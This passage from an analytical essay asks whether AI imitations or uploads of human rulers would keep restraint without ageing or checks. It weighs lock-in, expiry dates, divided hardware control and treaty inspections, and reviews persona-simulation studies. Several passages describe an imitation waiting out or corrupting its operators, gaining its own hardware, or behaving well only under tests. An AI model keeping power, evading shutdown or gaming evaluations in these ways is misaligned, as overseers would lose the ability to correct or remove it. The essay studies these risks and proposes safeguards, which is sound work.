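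MacAskill thinks the competition might end, because if AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could become a decisive one. He adds that a leader who was secure for only ten years could use them to become secure for the next twenty, and use those to prepare for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the leader's position improves quickly enough. Ten such stages would cover about 10,000 years. If the leader had a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, the chance of keeping power throughout would be 35%. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each stage, that chance would be about 81%.

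Hanson is right that copying alone doesn't give anyone such a lead. But MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on immortality producing the lead, because a mortal leader might gain it first and then use a copyable imitation to keep it. No state has ever dominated the whole world, so history is little guide to whether a lead in AI could let one do so.

### Which checks could people build?

People could design new checks before any imitation had that much power. But rulers have often ignored written limits, and in Boix and Svolik's model, a council binds a ruler only while his allies can still rebel. Any limit on an imitation would likewise have to be one that someone other than the imitation could enforce.

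An expiry date is the most direct substitute for death. A law might let an imitation hold office for eight years, then require its operators to shut it down. The law would have to cover every copy, including earlier saves, because limiting each copy separately would not limit the ruler. Shulman's copies each work for a short time, but the same mind would hold its posts forever. Unlike death, an expiry date has to be enforced, and it does nothing if the imitation controls its own hardware or if its operators would rather keep it.

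Power could also rotate among imitations of different people. If an imitation of someone from another party took over after Marrow's eight years, her opponents would have a reason to wait, and nobody could fill every future term with copies of herself. A stored successor can't grow impatient or plot a coup, which solves the crown prince problem. But in Meng's account of African autocracies, successors restrained rulers because they had money, appointments and supporters of their own. A switched-off successor has none of these, so other people would have to insist on starting it. Rotation might also limit each ruler without limiting the group that chose whom to imitate, much as Mexico's ruling party outlasted its presidents.

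Divided control of hardware looks more promising because it can make refusal easier than it was under human rulers. To overthrow a king, several people had to act together, and each preferred that somebody else go first. An imitation's permission to run could lapse every year unless its operators renewed it, so those who objected would only have to withhold their consent. Suppose each of five independent operators has a 30% chance of daring to refuse a dangerous imitation, and a 5% chance of refusing a harmless one out of greed or by mistake.

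| Refusals needed to stop the imitation | Chance of stopping a dangerous one | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 23% |
| 2 | 47% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% |

A rule that lets any one operator stop the imitation works best against a tyrant, but it also lets each operator blackmail a good government. Requiring two refusals might be a reasonable compromise. The numbers hold only if the operators decide independently, which they wouldn't if they all feared the same punishment or belonged to the same company. The arrangement also fails once the imitation has enough hardware of its own. A new data centre under its sole control would be like Marrow taking troops from her allies, and the operators would have to stop the imitation before the data centre was running.

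The same principle applies to automated armies. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A few battalions can be enough for a coup, so splitting the machines among five commanders helps only if the other four would intervene when one attempts it. Keeping human soldiers in some posts would more directly preserve the power to refuse orders. But Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence to fall behind states that don't, so rival states might have to agree to keep human soldiers.

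Davidson and his colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. They hope that no one person could remove some of them, such as government oversight of AI companies. They also think that leaders may not consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. That is plausible for a politician who has never thought of ruling alone, but less so for an imitation of someone who has spent a lifetime looking for such opportunities.

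Competing imitations could enforce limits on one another, as Wyeth hopes. Hanson expects all the copies of one person to form a clan, and shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities. He thinks this would be costly, with a lot of lobbying, but it would at least give each clan some protection from the others. He also thinks uploads would make strong central rulers more feasible, because a ruler could think faster than everyone else and put temporary copies of herself in the posts that required the most trust. Competition therefore has to start before one clan is far ahead, and the clans need separate hardware so that one can't switch off the rest.

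Shulman proposes a way for rival states to hold each other to a treaty. Suppose copies of one person govern the first state, copies of another govern the second, and the two have agreed not to build a certain weapon. Joint teams of copies from both sides inspect each country. They can send only short, public messages, and afterward their operators restore them to a save made before the inspection, so they take no military secrets home. Governments hate to let human inspectors in partly because humans can't be made to forget what they saw.

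Such inspections would enforce whatever the rulers had agreed, which might be to keep each other in power. Shulman acknowledges that the same methods could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. Rivals are a useful check for ordinary people only if some rivals have a reason to care about those people. Subjects can give them that reason by controlling part of the hardware or doing work the government still needs.

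Whoever enforces these limits must also keep doing so for as long as the imitation exists. Suppose a board of human operators has a 1% chance per year of falling under the imitation's influence through bribery, threats or careless appointments. The chance of this happening at least once in a century is 63%. Because the board's members will age and retire, the imitation can wait for a weaker board. The operators would therefore need a good succession rule, and an imitation that expected to outlive them would have a strong reason to try to influence who replaced them.

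## Would a faithful imitation keep the restraint of the person it copies?

A faithful imitation of a restrained person can still behave differently from her because its situation is different. How differently depends on why she was restrained and what the imitation learned from her. Defenders of imitations hope that a faithful copy would share her restraint and not want to keep power, which would make the job easier for the operators who control its hardware.

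### Trait or response?

Restraint might be a fixed trait, in which case someone who had it would give up power as readily when surrounded by loyal guards as in a parliament. Or it might be a response to living among equals who can hit back. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists ways tribes seem to have limited their leaders' power, from criticism and ridicule to desertion, removal and assassination. A person who grew up under these checks might behave modestly out of habit, then stop once they no longer applied to her.

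Most people are probably a mixture. Suppose we score restraint out of 10 and write it as

t + s × c,

where t is the fixed part, c is the strength of the checks on a person, from 0 to 1, and s is how strongly she responds to them. Governor Adler has t = 8 and s = 0, and Governor Brandt has t = 2 and s = 6. Under full checks both score 8, and nobody could tell them apart from their records. Without checks Adler still scores 8, but Brandt falls to 2.

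A faithful copy of Brandt inherits his s as well as his t, so it would also fall to 2. Brandt would have done the same in its place, so this would not be a copying error.

Thorsen's obituary data suggested that some dictators have ideological aims. She argues that threats and constraints influence a dictator's priorities but not his core motives. Even if she is right, a dictator's conduct could change a great deal without those constraints, as Stalin's did once his colleagues could no longer remove him.

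### Does holding power change people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that evolution may have disposed people to change once they gain power. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he describes revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, then become corrupt themselves without having planned to. In his account, their ancestors left more descendants by behaving the same way, and sincerity helped because people are poor liars.

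If this is right, the disposition is already in the brain of a person who has never held power, and he can't discover it by examining his intentions. An upload would inherit it, while an imitation trained on his behaviour might not if all the records came from before he gained power, so the less faithful copy could be safer. But a language model is also trained on accounts of many revolutionaries who became tyrants, and it might use those to predict how he would behave in power.

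The theory is hard to test. It fits rulers who spent their power on luxury and relatives better than it fits Stalin, who seems to have used his power mostly to gain more of it. Ordinary learning could also produce the change, since an official who bends a rule and goes unpunished will probably bend another. Yudkowsky himself thinks people can resist the temptation.

Experiments give more direct evidence, though on a much smaller scale. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) paid people to play games in which a leader decided everyone's earnings. The leader could either benefit the group or increase her own earnings by less than the others lost. According to Government Executive (2014), the subjects came from a Swiss university and the researchers chose the leaders at random. Greedy people therefore couldn't seek out the job the way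 they can in politics.

In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders with more followers or more freedom to act were more corrupt. The second, with 240 people, followed leaders over time. Honest people made fewer antisocial choices at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. In terms of the governors' scores, honest people had a higher t but no lower s.

Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone, which suggests that power affects some people more strongly than others. An upload would have no testosterone unless its builders simulated it. They might keep it low, but then the copy would not be exact.

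These leaders held power only within a game, and the researchers could see everything they did. The experiments are good evidence that power can change conduct in the short run, but we can learn little from them about how far the change would go in someone who ruled a country for decades. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, also says that power can improve moral behaviour as well as worsen it. One theory is that powerful people care more about rules because rules protect their position. This theory gives little reason to expect restraint from a ruler whom nobody can threaten, because such a ruler doesn't need the protection.

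### Honesty without equals

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might acquire human-like motives, asks in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* whether honesty and helpfulness depend on a balance of power. He presents the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. His subject is a future AI that learns the way a brain does, but he thinks uploads would raise some of the same concerns.

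Both speakers start from a drive that Byrnes calls Approval Reward, which makes us feel good when people we like or admire think well of us and bad when they don't. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A mind far more capable than everyone around it could invent lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would have no reason to imagine getting caught. On this view, Approval Reward keeps people honest only among others of comparable power.

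The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but hardly cares about annoying people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is sure he's right. Pride in being honest explains that pattern, while fear of disapproval doesn't. People can also care about how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't punish them or be brainwashed into admiring them.

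The pessimist answers that pride may need to be renewed. People start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others, so their self-image may depend on occasionally meeting someone who could catch them out. This kind of restraint would look like a fixed trait for years after the checks had gone. If half of what remained faded every 20 years, a ruler who escaped all checks at 50 would still have half of it at 70, but an imitation would have only about 3% left after a century.

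Byrnes's optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power. Lee is weak evidence because he grew old like everyone else and, as the optimist concedes, never had absolute power. Byrnes himself concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under particular conditions.

One of those conditions may be how a person came to value honesty. Byrnes suspects that an AI that learned to be honest by winning the approval of people it admired would mostly learn to seem honest. Pride in honesty may be more stable if it grows out of something a person already likes or dislikes, as Byrnes thinks his own grew out of hating to feel confused. By the same reasoning, someone who finds giving orders tedious might be safer to copy than someone who once gave up power and was widely praised for it.

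Byrnes also insists that fear of getting caught is very different from being nice. A ruthless AI that was afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan. An imitation that doesn't age can wait much longer than any human conspirator.

### Retiring without growing old

Even if a person's restraint were entirely a fixed trait, an imitation trained on behaviour would have to learn it from records. Nearly all such records come from mortal people subject to checks, so whatever the imitation does without those checks is extrapolation. Cohen and Hutter rely on the observation that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, but this also means that an imitation that gained such control could not be compared with any person who had.

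In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth treats this kind of generalization as a fairly ordinary but unsolved machine-learning problem. He adds that Cohen and others were more pessimistic about it in a later paper. An upload avoids part of the problem because it simulates the brain instead of guessing from records, but it could still end up in conditions that no brain has experienced. Wyeth accepts, for example, that running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything around it could eventually drive it insane.

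Suppose General Marrow would retire at 70 because her strength was failing. She values staying in office at a constant 10 points. The burden of the work is 6 points at 60 and rises by 0.4 a year as she weakens, so it reaches 10 at 70, and she leaves. Engineers make an imitation of her at 60 and run it on hardware that does not weaken with age, so its burden stays at 6. The table shows what the imitation does ten years later, depending on which rule it learned.

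| Rule the imitation learned | What it does when Marrow would have been 70 |
|---|---|
| Retire at 70 | Retires |
| Retire when the work becomes too hard | Stays for as long as it runs |
| Do what the ageing Marrow would have done | Retires, and blames its failing strength |

All three rules fit Marrow's life equally well, because old age and weakness came together. Testing the rules on other officials who weakened by 70 would also give each the same score. To tell the rules apart, the engineers would need people who were still strong at 70. If eight out of ten such people had stayed in office, the imitation should probably learn to retire when the work becomes too hard. But even those eight expected to die within a few decades, and there are no records of anyone still vigorous at 150.

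An imitation of Marrow could retire when the ageing Marrow would have, which copies her actions, or only when the work becomes too hard for it, which copies her reasons. It isn't obvious which is more faithful. If doctors had cured her ageing, she would have stayed, so the imitation that stays is a better copy of how she makes decisions. Making an imitation more accurate could therefore remove the behaviour that led people to trust it. Imitations of the hundred imaginary rulers who retired in old age would all retire if they copied the dates, but only ten would if they copied the reasons and did not age.

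An imitation might also wrongly act as if it were mortal. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using about 175 survey answers from each person. One of their example questions is about the person's chances of living to a certain age. To imitate the person well, the model has to answer as someone who will die.

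An imitation of Marrow that did this in office might choose an heir and step down on time. But anyone could tell it the truth, and an imitation clever enough to govern would notice that it had been in power for 90 years. Its engineers could try to keep it ignorant, but a ruler with false beliefs about her own body would be easy to manipulate. Once the imitation understood its situation, it would still want to stay for the same reasons as Marrow, but none of her reasons for leaving would apply to it.

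### How closely can models copy a person?

Those difficulties would arise even with a very good imitation, and current ones are still imperfect. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs captures a whole person.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the most encouraging results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since updated with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys. Given the interviews and surveys, the model matched 72.8% of their answers to further questions about politics, religion, family and similar subjects. Guessing the most common answer each time would have matched 59.3%, and the people themselves matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. The model therefore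 closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

The model did much worse at predicting what participants did with real money. They played five games that tested, for example, how much they would share and whether they would trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions missed by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for every participant would have missed by 0.28, while participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The model's predictions were no better with the interviews and surveys than with basic demographic facts.

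Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when money and reputation are at stake. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity most among more self-interested people. Such people resemble Governor Brandt, and an interview might not distinguish them from people like Adler.

Averages can also make imitations look more personal than they are. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) therefore splits each answer into the average person's answer and the individual's deviation from it. If the average answer is 60 out of 100 and one woman answers 80, her deviation is 20. About 2,000 people had answered some questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could separate lasting differences from noise. They found 61% of the variation in deviations was lasting.

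Most of this lasting part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. The language model recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. In all four of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model. Further training on human answers made one set of imitations vary almost as widely as real people, but both retrained models captured less about each individual than before.

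Park and colleagues probably got better results because they used a newer model, had richer material, and asked many questions about social and political attitudes. Ahn and colleagues also found that models captured people's policy preferences far better than their other answers. Imitations may therefore reproduce a person's politics long before they reproduce her behavior.

People with unusual personalities are harder to imitate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by giving them people's Facebook posts and having them complete a personality questionnaire as each person. The models did best with people near the middle of each scale. For people at the extremes, their answers often stayed close to the middle, or they did well at one end and badly at the other. More text didn't reliably help. The models tested were older, including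 GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better. But Garzón and colleagues also found too few extreme answers, even with 175 survey answers per person. An unusually restrained person is an extreme case, so her imitation might be closer to average than she is.

An imitation can also seem nicer than the person it copies. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports further results from the large test in which twins correlated only weakly with their humans. The twins' answers described others as fair and trustworthy more often than the people's answers did, and seemed more socially desirable. A questionnaire about power might therefore make an imitation look more restrained than the person it copies.

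*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner and colleagues, 2025) used language models to imitate sitting members and predict their votes. The predictions scored 0.793 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). That is a respectable result, but these politicians answer to parties and face elections. It therefore shows only that a model can predict politicians who are under checks, which is the situation the records already cover.

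### Choosing, asking and testing

Defenders of imitations can reply that developers could copy someone unusually restrained rather than a typical ruler. This would also avoid the historical record's bias towards people who fought their way to power.

How well this works depends on how common suitable people are. Suppose that 5% of candidates would stay restrained without checks, and that a test passes 90% of them but also 10% of everyone else. The share of those passing who are really suitable is

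(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%.

If 30% of candidates were suitable, the share would rise to 79%. But nobody knows how accurate such a test would be, because we have never been able to observe how the candidates behave without checks. Park and colleagues propose asking people to divide imaginary sums of money, which might show who is generous even when there is no reputation to gain. Whoever can afford to build the imitation may also choose to copy himself.

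Developers could also tell the copy in advance that it won't age and that nobody will be able to remove it, then ask what it would do. This would screen out copies that say they would keep power. It wouldn't catch a copy that sincerely expects to behave well, like Yudkowsky's revolutionary, or one that gives the answer people want to hear.

Developers could learn more by briefly running the copy in charge of a simulated country without rivals and seeing whether it gave up power. If it believed the country was real, they could observe how a particular person behaves when the checks are gone, which history never shows. They could also repeat the experiment with different crises and temptations. The result would mean little if the copy suspected a test. Wyeth accepts that an upload forced to work constantly without reward might turn against its original, so the tests might also damage the loyalty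 they were meant to measure.

A short trial also can't rule out a slow change. Suppose developers run 100 copies for ten years each and none of them abuses its power. Even if the copies behaved independently, which copies of one person might not, that result would be consistent with a risk of about 0.3% a year per copy. At that rate, an imitation would have a 78% chance of abusing its power at some point in 500 years. An expiry date would reduce this risk if somebody could still enforce it.

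If restraint is mainly a response to equals, the best remedy may be to provide equals. Wyeth would like to live in a world of competing human emulations, and in such a world even a copy of Governor Brandt might behave well. But imitations of many people may be much alike if they all run on the same language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins that Peng and colleagues tested were closer on average to the same model with no personal information (a difference of 0.175) than to their own humans (0.252). With a newer model and fuller records, Park and colleagues found the opposite, as their imitations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic version 64% of the time.

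Even very diverse imitations would be equals only of one another. As with rival states, ordinary people would benefit only if some imitations were willing to defend them.
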